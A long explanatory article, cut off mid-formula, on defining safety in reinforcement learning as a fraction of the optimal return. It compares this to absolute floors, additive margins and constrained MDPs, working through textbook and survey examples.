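# Defining Safety in Reinforcement Learning as a Fraction of the Optimal Return

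## Returns, optimal policies and what "safe" refers to

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward over time. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Go, fly model helicopters and dispatch buses. When an agent controls something physical, people want to know whether its behaviour is safe. One option is to call the behaviour safe if it earns, on average, at least a chosen fraction of the most reward that any behaviour could earn.

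### The decision problem

The agent's task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. It is called "Markov" because the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

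Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the idea in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, with an office robot that collects empty soda cans. The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. With a high battery, it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. With a low battery, it can also return to its base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of +1. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains the battery completely. Somebody then has to rescue the robot and fully recharge it, and the robot receives a reward of −3.

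A policy is a rule for acting that gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. "Search while the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "pick any available action at random".

The return is the total reward that one run of a policy collects, with later rewards scaled down:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

This scaling is called discounting. If γ is 0.9, each reward is worth nine-tenths of what it would have been worth a step earlier. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. Discounting also shrinks the penalties for later accidents, so the −3 for a rescue on the eleventh step adds only about −1 to the return.

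### One run and the average over many

The outcome of each action is partly random, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. A robot that searches on a low battery may fill its bin on one run and lose all its charge at the first attempt on another. The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over all possible runs from the start state, weighted by their probability. The value of a state is the same kind of average, taken from that state onwards. Sutton and Barto explain that an agent can estimate it by averaging the returns that followed each visit to the state. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of visits grows.

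An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Every finite MDP has at least one such policy, and J* denotes its expected return.

Sutton and Barto leave the robot's probabilities open, so suppose that a successful step of searching yields 2 cans on average, a step of waiting yields 1, and γ is 0.9. Suppose also that a search leaves a high battery high 80% of the time and drains a low battery 40% of the time. Let H and L be the values of the high and low states under the policy of searching when high and recharging when low. Recharging takes one step and earns nothing, so L = 0.9H. Searching when high earns 2 and leads to either state, so H = 2 + 0.9(0.8H + 0.2L). Substituting for L gives H = 2/0.118, or about 16.9. The same method works for other policies.

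| Policy | Expected return from a high battery | Share of the best | Average steps between rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 16.9 | 100% | never rescued |
| Always search | 14.4 | 85% | 7.5 |
| Choose at random | 13.3 | 78% | 42.5 |
| Always wait | 10.0 | 59% | never rescued |

The first policy is optimal under these assumptions. The second-best policy is the one whose robot needs rescuing most often.

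Every return in the table is an average, which can hide very bad individual runs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example of this that Matthias Heger devised in 1994. It compares two policies, the first with an expected return of 311 + 2γ and the second with 310 + 2γ. The first policy's worst run returns only 44 + 2γ, whereas the second's still returns 310 + 2γ, so most people with something to lose would choose the second. The survey's general point is that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses.

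García and Fernández define "return" as the expected sum of rewards, while Sutton and Barto's textbook uses the word for the sum from a single run. The textbook's usage suits questions of safety better, because a minimum on the average doesn't guarantee that every run will meet it.

J* is usually unknown. Computing it exactly requires accurate knowledge of the environment's probabilities, enough computing power, and states that have the Markov property. Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years. Agents can play backgammon extremely well without anyone computing the optimum, but a definition of safety that refers to the optimum is hard to apply when the optimum is unknown.

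### Two things people mean by "safe"

Sometimes "safe" means that performance does not fall too low. Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-CoLA*, train a controller for flex-route buses, which follow a fixed route but can leave it to pick up passengers on request. The reward is the number of passengers served. Their safety requirement is that the algorithm has at most a small, chosen probability of producing a policy whose expected performance is below a given baseline. Safety here concerns how many passengers the buses serve, not whether they collide with anything.

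In other work, "safe" means that harm stays within a limit, which may be zero. *SafeAdapt* (2026) starts from a list of which actions are unsafe in which states. A policy is safe if its most probable action is safe in every state where an unsafe action is available. This definition does not depend on reward, so if standing still is always a safe action, a useless robot that never moves counts as safe.

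The two meanings need not agree. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving raises the car's expected return even as it causes more collisions. A heavier fine helps, but Bista (2026) warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that even a penalty of −100 for a collision doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid one, because it may still accept the collision if enough reward follows.

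The problem is worse when the designer leaves a harm out of the reward altogether. Sutton and Barto mention that one might give the can-collecting robot negative rewards when it bumps into things. Without these penalties, the return does not account for collisions, and a policy that earns the full J* could still knock people over in the corridor.

Both meanings appear in the widely cited definition from García and Fernández's survey, which describes safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where the designer also needs to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, deployment, or both. "Reasonable system performance" is the first meaning and "respect safety constraints" is the second. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) sort the literature's uses of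 "safe" into four groups: consistent performance, constraints that hold, an objective that matches what people want, and a way for humans to intervene. They place the survey's definition in the first two.

Because of the "and/or", the definition covers methods that only protect performance as well as methods that only limit harm, so readers cannot tell from the label "safe reinforcement learning" alone which of these a given method offers. The definition also does not quantify "reasonable". A fraction of the optimal return would be one way to do so, but many others would fit just as well.

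Not everyone accepts the performance meaning of safety. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list five definitions, from the dictionary's to one that forbids states people have labelled unsafe, and none concerns a level of performance. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that any approach based solely on the return from a single fixed reward function confuses how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it. This may be too strict about terminology, since a bus operator can sensibly call a drop in service a risk. But it is hard to fault as a warning that a high return doesn't prove safety, since the crashing car also gets a high return.

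### During learning and afterwards

García and Fernández's sentence contains a second "and/or", between learning and deployment. In deployment, the agent uses the finished policy it arrived at through learning. Learning requires exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences the agent cannot yet predict. Without exploration, the can-collecting robot would never find out that recharging on a low battery is better than searching. A common method, ε-greedy, is to take a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise take the action that currently looks best.

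Random actions are harmless in a board game, but García and Fernández point out that ε-greedy exploration may crash a helicopter constantly. Changing the exploration method doesn't remove the risk, because an agent that starts with no outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can mark that state as bad, and some bad states are irreversible. OpenAI gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. At the start of training, the arm may flail about, and people may be working next to it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats every interaction as exploratory, and therefore potentially catastrophic, for as long as the system's dynamics remain uncertain.

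A policy can therefore behave well once trained even if it behaved dangerously while learning. For this reason, Bista lists safety during training and safety after deployment as separate requirements, and does not accept a robot learning quickly by crashing repeatedly. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) attributes the problem to the objective, since maximising expected return does not by itself account for unsafe decisions along the way or for the risks of exploring.

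Training in a simulator avoids most of the damage, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. But Kang and colleagues note that policies trained in simulation often perform worse under real conditions, so harmless training doesn't prove that deployment will be safe. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend scoring an algorithm separately on how well the final policy does the task, whether it respects its safety limits, and how much harm the agent caused per step over the whole of training.

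The distinction matters for any minimum on expected return, because J(π) describes one fixed policy and a learning agent goes through many. A designer could apply the minimum only to the last policy or to every policy, but the second requirement is much harder to meet. In the table above, a robot that starts by choosing at random earns 78% of the optimum, so a minimum of 80% throughout learning would rule out its first attempts. The designer would have to supply a better starting policy. García and Fernández describe one example, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition, which began its search with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies.

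A policy is safe if its expected return is at least a certain fraction, chosen by the designer, of the optimal policy's expected return. If the fraction is 80% for the can-collecting robot, two policies in the table pass, the optimal one and the one that leaves the robot stranded every seven or eight steps. The policy of always waiting fails, although the robot never needs rescuing under it. The reward already includes a penalty for each rescue, yet a guarantee of 80% of the optimal return still doesn't rule out frequent stranding.

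## The criterion stated exactly

In symbols, a policy π passes if

J(π) ≥ κJ*

Here κ (kappa), the retained fraction, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The right-hand side is a return floor, the lowest expected return the designer will accept. There are two simpler ways to set a floor. An additive margin allows the expected return to fall short of the optimum by up to a fixed amount ε, so the condition becomes J(π) ≥ J* − ε. (This ε is unrelated to the one in ε-greedy exploration.) An absolute floor, which García and Fernández describe, is a fixed number b, so the condition is J(π) ≥ b.

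For a single task with a known optimum, the choice among the three conditions makes no difference. The can-collecting robot's J* is 16.9, so a retained fraction κ of 80% gives a floor of 13.6. Setting the margin ε to 3.4 or b to 13.6 gives the same floor. The three conditions coincide when ε = (1 − κ)J* and b = κJ*.

The three criteria set different minimum returns when the task changes. Suppose the robot moves to another building where every reward is half as large, so J* drops from 17 to 8.5. The 80% floor drops to 6.8. The margin of 3.4 allows returns as low as 5.1, which is 60% of the optimum. The absolute floor stays at 13.6, which no policy can reach.

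The fraction avoids this problem as long as J* isn't negative, because κJ* is then no higher than J* and the optimal policy passes. This is convenient for a designer who doesn't know what return is achievable. But if the best available policy is poor, a policy that earns only 80% as much also passes. With an absolute floor, the designer would have found that no policy passed and could have left the robot switched off.

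Even when a passing policy exists, it may be infeasible to find. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) studied tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state and chooses each action based only on what it currently sees. They proved that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a policy worth at least a given fraction of the best one. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The result holds whether the required fraction is 1% or 99%.

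### Negative and shifted returns

The criterion works only if J* is positive, and in many tasks it isn't. A designer who wants a robot to reach a door quickly might give it a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. If J* = −100 and κ = 0.9, the floor is −90, which is higher than the optimal return, so no policy passes. Lowering κ to 0.5 raises the floor further, to −50. If J* is 0, the floor is 0 for every κ, and only optimal policies pass.

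When a task has only penalties, the designer can set an upper limit on their total instead of a lower limit on the return. Arora (2010), in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms*, defines an approximation ratio α for both kinds of problem. A solution must be worth at least α times the optimum in a maximisation problem, and at most α times the optimum in a minimisation problem, where α is at least 1. If the quickest route to the door takes 100 steps and α is 1.1, the robot may take up to 110. This doesn't help when a task mixes rewards with penalties and the total can be positive or negative.

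Even when all the returns are positive, the fraction depends on where the designer puts zero. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both J(π) and J* by 10 and leaves the ratio alone. Adding a constant does not. In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward raises discounted values by c/(1 − γ), as Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, point out. Take a policy with J(π) = 8 in a task with J* = 10 and γ = 0.99. It retains 80%. Now add 1 to every reward. Both returns rise by 100, to 108 and 110, and the policy retains 98.2%. The agent behaves exactly as it did before. The optimal policy hasn't changed either, because every policy gained the same amount. (In tasks that end, the constant can also change which policy is best, since an agent that drags out a run collects it more often.)

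The additive margin has the opposite weakness, because it changes with the scale of the rewards. The gap in this example is 2 both before and after the shift, but multiplying the rewards by 10 makes it 20. Lusena and colleagues use this in a proof, where they take an algorithm that estimates the optimal return to within a fixed margin and multiply all the rewards by a number large enough to make that margin as small a percentage of the optimum as they like.

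The discount factor also changes what a margin means. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step and another policy earns 0.9. Their returns are 10 and 9 if γ is 0.9, but 100 and 90 if γ is 0.99. The retained fraction is 90% in both cases, while the gap grows from 1 to 10. Returns often grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) restates the usual margin as a shortfall per time step.

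### Measuring from a reference point

The repair for both the sign problem and the shift problem is to measure gains from a reference policy instead of from zero. If J₀ is that policy's expected return, the condition becomes

(J(π) − J₀) / (J* − J₀) ≥ κ

Any constant added to the returns cancels in the subtractions, and any multiplier cancels in the division. The criterion also works when returns are negative. If J* = −100, J₀ = −1,000 and κ = 0.9, the floor is −190, which the optimal policy exceeds.

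One natural reference point is the worst possible policy. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013), a paper about which data to discard when a stream overloads a system, gives two definitions. The first measures the shortfall as a share of the maximum, which must be positive, and the second as a share of the distance between the maximum and the minimum. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a theoretical paper on inferring rewards from behaviour, uses normalised regret, where regret is the return an agent loses by not following the best policy.

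The can-collecting robot shows how much the criterion depends on the reference. Its worst policy is to wait forever, which earns 10.0. The last column of the table shows what would change if engineers added one more action, tipping cans back onto the floor, which earns −5 per step. A robot that only tipped cans would earn −50.

| Policy | Share of J* | Share of J* after adding 1 to every reward | Share of the gain over the worst policy | The same, once the robot can tip out cans |
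|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always search | 85% | 90% | 63% | 96% |
| Choose at random among the original actions | 78% | 86% | 47% | 95% |
| Always wait | 59% | 74% | 0% | 90% |

With κ at 80%, two policies pass in the first column, three in the second, one in the third and all four in the last, although no robot's behaviour changes between columns. Adding an action that no sensible policy would use was enough for the policy of waiting forever to pass.

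A designer can avoid this by choosing a particular policy as the reference, such as acting at random or leaving the robot switched off. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly report scores this way, with random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. These scores can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. If random action is the zero point for the can-collecting robot, searching all the time scores 30% and waiting scores −89%.

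Normalising makes the fraction independent of the reward's units and zero point, but it requires the designer to choose a baseline as well as κ. A statement that a policy "retains 90%" means little unless the designer specifies both the baseline and the return that the 90% refers to.

### Choices the formula leaves open

J(π) is the average return from the start state. A designer could instead require the policy to retain the fraction from every state. Learning theorists usually define near-optimality this way. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, for example, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) call a policy ε-optimal if its value is within ε of the optimum in every state. If the can-collecting robot searches all the time, it retains 85% of the optimum from a high battery but only 74% from a low one. It therefore passes an 80% test at the start state but fails the same test applied to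 every state. The stricter version matters most when some states are impossible to leave.

An average can hide very bad runs, so a designer could instead require the return of a single run to reach κJ* with, say, 99% probability. Dann, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Certificates*, use the expected return because nobody can accurately predict the reward of the next run in a random environment. They suggest that high-stakes uses may need guarantees that account for this variability.

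A third version applies the floor to the running total that an agent has collected since it began learning. This covers the learning period, which a test of the final policy does not, but it lets good stretches pay for bad ones. Dann and colleagues make a similar complaint about limits on total regret, which don't reveal in which episodes the agent did badly. (An episode is one run of a task that ends and starts again.)

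The criterion also depends on which policies are considered when finding the optimal return. Suppose a self-driving car can earn 100 by driving recklessly and at most 60 by driving carefully. If reckless policies are included, an 80% floor is 80, so every careful policy fails and only a reckless one can count as safe.

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) avoid this in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* by comparing their agent with the best safe policy. In their setting, a negative reward marks a dangerous action. The benchmark is the best policy that uses only actions from which the agent can return to a known safe region without incurring a negative reward. They consider the unrestricted optimum an unfair standard because it might take dangerous actions.

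In the car example, the restricted optimum is 60 and the floor falls to 48, so careful policies can pass. The reckless policy also passes, with a return of 100. Changing the benchmark removes the pressure to cause harm but doesn't forbid it. Roderick and colleagues therefore separately require that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs.

### When nobody knows the optimum

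J* is usually unknown, so in practice the floor is κ times an estimate of J*. The effective fraction of the optimal return is then κ multiplied by the estimate and divided by the true J*. If this fraction exceeds 1, no policy can meet the floor. With κ = 0.9, overestimating J* by 10% raises the effective fraction to 0.99, and overestimating it by more than about 11% raises it above 1. Underestimating J* by 20% lowers it to 0.72.

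A common way to estimate J* is to train one policy for reward alone and use its return. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) does this to find varied ways to make a simulated body stand or walk. Each later policy must differ as much as possible from the earlier ones while keeping a fraction of the first one's reward, such as 90%. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) imposes the same fraction but trains all the policies together, so the floor moves as the first policy improves. Because no policy can beat the true optimum, any error other than measurement noise makes the estimate too low and the floor too lenient.

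For safety, it is better to overestimate J* than to underestimate it. A policy that earns at least κ times an upper bound on J* also earns at least κJ*, although some good policies may fail this test. Arora asks the same question about algorithms in general, namely how anyone can guarantee a fraction of an optimum that is too hard to compute. The usual answer is to compare the solution with a bound that is easier to compute.

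Dann and colleagues turn this into a working method. Their algorithms choose actions optimistically, which already involves computing an upper bound on the optimal return. From the same model of the environment, they also compute a lower bound on the current policy's return. The policy can fall short of the optimum by at most the difference between these bounds. The algorithms report this difference, called a "certificate", before each episode so that people can step in if it is too large. The certificates are additive, but when rewards are non-negative, the two bounds also give a fraction. If the policy earns at least 70 and the optimum is at most 100, the policy earns at least 70% of the optimal return.

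J* is sometimes easier to estimate than to achieve. *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* (Kong and Valiant, 2019) proved this for certain bandit problems, which are simpler tasks where actions don't affect later situations. In those cases, accurately estimating the best possible reward takes far fewer samples than finding a policy that earns it. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (Lee, Kong and colleagues, 2023) showed that the general problem is hard, but also gave a practical algorithm that uses few samples to estimate an upper bound on the optimum, which is what a cautious floor needs. Both results leave out the long-term consequences of actions, which account for much of the danger in reinforcement learning.

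### The same inequality in learning theory

Learning theorists have long used near-optimality as a measure of success. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees. An algorithm has such a guarantee if, after a specified number of episodes, it outputs a policy within ε of the optimum ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably").

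For a task with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the number of episodes needed in the worst case to get within ε of the optimal return J* grows roughly as SAH³/ε². Guaranteeing at least a fraction κ of J* means getting within ε = (1 − κ)J*. Raising κ from 90% to 99% makes ε ten times smaller, so the agent needs about a hundred times as many episodes.

Nothing in the definition concerns harm. Steier motivates these guarantees with high-stakes examples, including a clinical trial that cannot give patients a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while an algorithm learns. But the basic guarantee covers only the final policy, so it would not protect those patients. Another type of PAC guarantee limits how many episodes fall more than ε short of optimal, but Dann and colleagues note that it doesn't show when those episodes occur. Steier recommends using the certificates from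 Dann and colleagues as a check before deployment, which fits the clinical example better.

Authors who want both properties tend to name them separately. Roderick and colleagues use the PAC condition for learning and the ban on dangerous actions for safety. Berdoz and Wattenhofer imagine an AI system that makes decisions for a society, with the welfare of the society's members as the reward. They call a policy "approximately aligned" if it comes within ε of the best achievable welfare from every state. They use "safe" for a weaker condition, an absolute floor on the welfare that remains achievable after each action.

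### The case for calling it safety

The inequality alone therefore doesn't justify the word "safe". Zahavy and his co-authors use the fraction in exactly this form and call the result near-optimal. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accepts that safe reinforcement learning is a broad concept but focuses on methods that optimise a policy under safety constraints, which it describes as a growing and powerful group.

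One justification for this definition is that poor performance is harmful in itself in some tasks. If the reward is a patient's health, a policy that loses half of the achievable benefit has hurt people. The argument is sound, but it supports an absolute minimum at least as well as a fraction of the optimal return. The medical example in *Policy Certificates* is a treatment that must reach a certain minimum outcome, and if the best achievable outcome for a patient is poor, 90% of it is still poor.

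The criterion is easier to defend when the reward includes a heavy penalty for each accident. García and Fernández make this argument about the helicopter competition, where crashes reduce the reward so much that the entry with the highest total must also have crashed less. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a policy can earn at most 100 before penalties, that the optimal policy earns all 100 without an accident, and that each accident subtracts 1,000. A policy that earns 90% of the optimal return can lose at most 10 per run to accidents on average, so it has at most one accident per hundred runs on average. If each accident subtracted only 10, the same 90% would allow one in every run.

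Several proofs support the general idea. *ROSARL* (2023) shows that if the penalty for ending in an unsafe state is large enough, an optimal policy also minimises the probability of ending in one. That result covers optimal policies, but requiring only a fraction of the optimal return also allows worse ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) comes closer to the criterion because its result includes near-optimal policies. It modifies the training task so that certain risky actions trigger an intervention, which ends the run with a penalty. It shows that, under conditions on the intervention rule, optimal policies never trigger an intervention and near-optimal policies are also safe.

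In all these cases, safety depends mostly on the penalty. A designer who relies on it has to know which events to penalise and how heavily, and cannot just choose an enormous number. If even the best policy in the example above had a 20% chance of an accident, the penalty of 1,000 would bring J* down to −100. A 90% floor would then be −90, which no policy could reach.

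## What García and Fernández and Moldovan and Abbeel say

Writers who define safety as a fraction of the optimal return usually cite García and Fernández's survey and Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, which appeared as a short workshop paper in 2011 and a longer conference paper in 2012. In both works, a designer can choose a threshold that a policy must meet, but neither work sets that threshold as a fraction of the optimal policy's return.

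### The survey's constrained criterion

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent tries to maximise and methods that keep the usual objective but change how the agent explores, for example by letting a teacher advise it.

The branch that changes the objective has four groups. Worst-case criteria rate a policy by its worst possible run. Risk-sensitive criteria balance expected return against a measure of risk, such as the return's variance. Constrained criteria maximise expected return among policies that satisfy certain conditions. The last group uses measures from finance, such as value at risk.

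Return floors belong to the constrained criterion, which the survey writes as

maximise E(R) subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every constraint i

Here R is the return, hᵢ is some function related to the return, and αᵢ is a threshold. The inequality can also point the other way. The agent looks for the best policy in Γ, the set of policies that satisfy the constraints. The survey calls Γ the space of policies "considered safe", so what counts as safe depends entirely on the constraints the designer picks. The survey's examples include a minimum expected return, a maximum variance, and a requirement that the agent can always get back to where it started. They also include the legal, business and resource limits in a system that New York State's tax department used to collect debts.

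In their survey, García and Fernández write the minimum expected return as E(R) ≥ α and credit it to a 2006 paper by Peter Geibel. This is the absolute floor, J(π) ≥ b, in different notation. They recommend it when the designer already knows a reasonably good policy and wants the agent to improve on it by exploring, without letting the expected return fall below a safety margin.

That setting matters because a floor doesn't change which policy has the highest return. If any policy has a return of at least α, so does the best one. The floor makes a difference only to the policies an agent uses before it finds the best one, or when the agent is maximising something other than the return the floor applies to.

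The survey also gives a looser, chance-constrained version, which it credits to Delage and Mannor, among others:

P(E(R) ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε

E(R) is already an average over runs, so the remaining uncertainty is about the environment rather than the outcome of an individual run. Suppose the designer of the can-collecting robot doesn't know whether a search drains a full battery 20% or 30% of the time. The same policy has a different expected return in each case. With ε at 5%, the policy's expected return must reach α with 95% probability, given what the designer believes about the battery.

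García and Fernández list three drawbacks of constrained methods. The threshold is hard to choose, since a poor choice makes the constraint too permissive or too restrictive. The constraints also don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term, so a helicopter can crash on its first flight even though its policy has an acceptable average. Finally, these methods identify risk with a return or variance that crosses a threshold, which García and Fernández consider unsuitable for most risky tasks.

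To support a similar objection to variance, the survey reproduces a grid from Geibel and Wysotzki's *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and the run ends if it enters an error state. A policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals, so a limit on variance would not rule it out. A minimum expected return would work better here, because a policy that seeks out error states has a low return. It would work worse in tasks where dangerous behaviour brings a high return, such as driving recklessly for high fares. Geibel and Wysotzki instead limit the probability of entering an error state, using a threshold that the user sets.

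### Geibel's two rewards

The paper behind the survey's E(R) ≥ α is more general than that formula suggests. Geibel, in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, gives the agent two reward functions. The agent maximises the expected total of one, V, while keeping the expected total of the other, C, at or above a threshold c:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≥ c

This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Geibel's example is a battery-powered robot that should collect as many items as possible without running out of energy. V counts the items, and C measures the energy used as a negative number. If c is −50, the robot may use at most 50 units of energy on average.

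When C measures something desirable, the constraint becomes a lower bound, and Geibel calls this a problem with "minimum gain". The survey's formula uses the same symbol, R, for the quantity the agent maximises and the quantity the constraint bounds. Geibel keeps the two separate, so the constraint can change which policy is best.

Geibel also doubts that an average is the right thing to limit in the battery example, since the robot should never run out of energy, or should do so only with some small probability. The paper therefore studies a second kind of problem, which limits the probability that a single run's total violates the constraint. Unlike the survey's chance-constrained version, this limit applies to individual runs.

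Geibel compared four algorithms on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, did best, and maximising a weighted sum of the two rewards did nearly as well. All the test problems limited costs, because Geibel considered such problems the most common in practice. The experiments therefore did not test a return floor, although the survey credits the paper with it.

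Geibel's experiments do use a fraction, setting the threshold for a single run at a quarter of the largest cost that could accumulate. But that maximum depends on the range of possible costs and the discount factor, not on how well the optimal policy performs.

### Three definitions from 2011

Moldovan and Abbeel start their workshop paper with a robot helicopter that has learned an aerobatic manoeuvre by watching an expert. To improve, it has to try variations, but it could crash, and repairs are expensive. Since no method can rule out every accident, they accept a low probability of crashing. They propose three definitions of safe exploration for different applications. Each should hold with a high probability that the user specifies.

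One definition of safety requires the agent to stay in states from which it can return. A crawling robot that explores an earthquake site, for instance, must not get stuck in rubble. Another requires the expected reward to stay above a minimum set by the user. The third requires the agent to stay in states listed as safe, which works when experts can write such a list. For example, experienced pilots could specify the speeds and angles from which a helicopter would still land safely if its controls were shut off.

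The example for the minimum reward is a chemical plant that experiments with its process settings to cut costs. The plant has to keep producing throughout, and safety means that revenue continues to cover expenses. Suppose expenses are $70,000 a day but the best possible process would bring in only $60,000. No process reaches the $70,000 minimum, which correctly shows that the plant cannot cover its expenses. If the minimum were instead 70% of the optimum, it would be $42,000, and processes that lose money would count as safe.

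García and Fernández use nearly the same words as this workshop paper to explain when a return floor is suitable, and they cite the paper a few paragraphs later. The two works are therefore not independent sources on this point.

All three definitions fit one mathematical form, which Moldovan and Abbeel call policy coupling:

maximise the expected total under μ, subject to the expected total under σ being at least b

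Here μ and σ are two sets of assumptions about rewards and transitions, with μ encoding what the agent gains by exploring and σ encoding safety. The same policy determines both totals. For the chemical plant, the total under σ is revenue and b is expenses. For the robot in the rubble, the total under σ is the probability of taking only moves it can eventually undo, and b is the lowest acceptable probability. The form resembles Geibel's but adds uncertainty about the environment.

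If no policy reaches b, the agent stops trying to explore and maximizes the safety total instead, without lowering b.

Policy coupling is easy when the transition probabilities are known, but it is NP-hard in general, which means that no fast method can always solve it unless P = NP. The authors therefore propose approximations and test one of them on a small grid, using the definition based on being able to get back. They didn't test the minimum-reward definition.

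### Getting back with probability δ

The following year's paper has the same title but focuses on one definition. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) begin with examples of how careful people learn. A novice helicopter pilot stays low enough to land safely by switching off the motor, and a skier avoids a valley with no lift back up.

Most exploration algorithms aren't cautious in this way. R-max, for example, adds a bonus for trying actions whose effects the agent doesn't yet know well. The guarantees for these algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Every mistake in such an environment is eventually reversible. A helicopter's environment isn't ergodic, because a crashed helicopter can't take off again.

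Requiring certainty of getting back would be too strict, since there is nearly always some tiny chance of a disastrous accident. Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a safety level, δ, between 0 and 1. The agent leaves a home state and follows an outbound policy. At some moment, the recall time T, someone calls it home, perhaps because fuel is running low. The agent then switches to a second policy for the journey back. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a homeward policy for which

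P(the agent reaches home after recall at time T) ≥ δ

This probability accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the environment, where the outbound policy has taken it by time T, and chance events on the way back. The recall time is usually also random, with the same small chance of recall at every step. In the paper's Mars experiment, recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. Because δ applies to the average over all recall times, a policy can count as safe even if the agent is less likely to get home late in a run than early in it.

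The word "return" has two meanings in these works. In García and Fernández's E(R) ≥ α, it means total reward. Moldovan and Abbeel also use "expected return" in this sense when they introduce their notation, but in their definition of δ-safety, "return policy" and "return with probability δ" refer to the agent going back home. A δ of 0.9 therefore means a 90% chance of getting home, not 90% of any reward.

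An agent can do well on one of the two quantities and badly on the other. An agent that never leaves home is δ-safe for every δ, but it may earn nothing. One that drives into a crater full of valuable minerals may earn nearly the optimal return but have no chance of getting out. Gu and colleagues accordingly credit Moldovan and Abbeel with an "ergodicity requirement" in their review. García and Fernández's table of methods lists Moldovan and Abbeel's work under ergodicity and Geibel's under E(R) ≥ α.

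### Simpler definitions that fail

The 2012 paper gives counter-examples to three definitions that might seem more natural.

Moldovan and Abbeel apply the word "safe" to whole policies rather than to individual states and actions, because safety can depend on how often the agent does something. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. Taking it once may be acceptable, but an agent that takes it seven times is more likely than not to get stuck, and one that repeats it forever is certain to. A designer therefore can't ensure safety by listing the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest. The same objection applies to the third of Moldovan and Abbeel's own definitions from the year before, the list of safe states.

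The definition of δ-safety requires a single policy for returning home that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible. A designer might also require only that each of these environments have some way home, but the agent may not know which way to take. In the paper's counter-example, the agent knows that there is a way back, but it is equally likely to be through either of two places. Setting out is risky because the agent can't tell which.

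The last mistake is to replace uncertainty about the environment with an average. A door might be either always locked or always unlocked, with equal probability. On average it opens half the time, so an agent that plans with this average expects to get through after a few tries, but there is a 50% chance that the agent will never get through. For the same reason, checking an expected return in a single best-guess model can miss the kind of permanent failure that matters most.

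### A condition that computers can check

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof, in the full version of the paper, turns a logic puzzle into a map. Each passage is open only if a certain statement in the puzzle is true, and a route home is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for safe policies would therefore solve these puzzles quickly, which no known algorithm can do in general.

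Their way round this is to check a stricter condition. They replace the many possible environments with one average environment, which on its own would repeat the mistake with the door. To correct for it, they subtract a penalty for each action whose outcome is uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P − p)]

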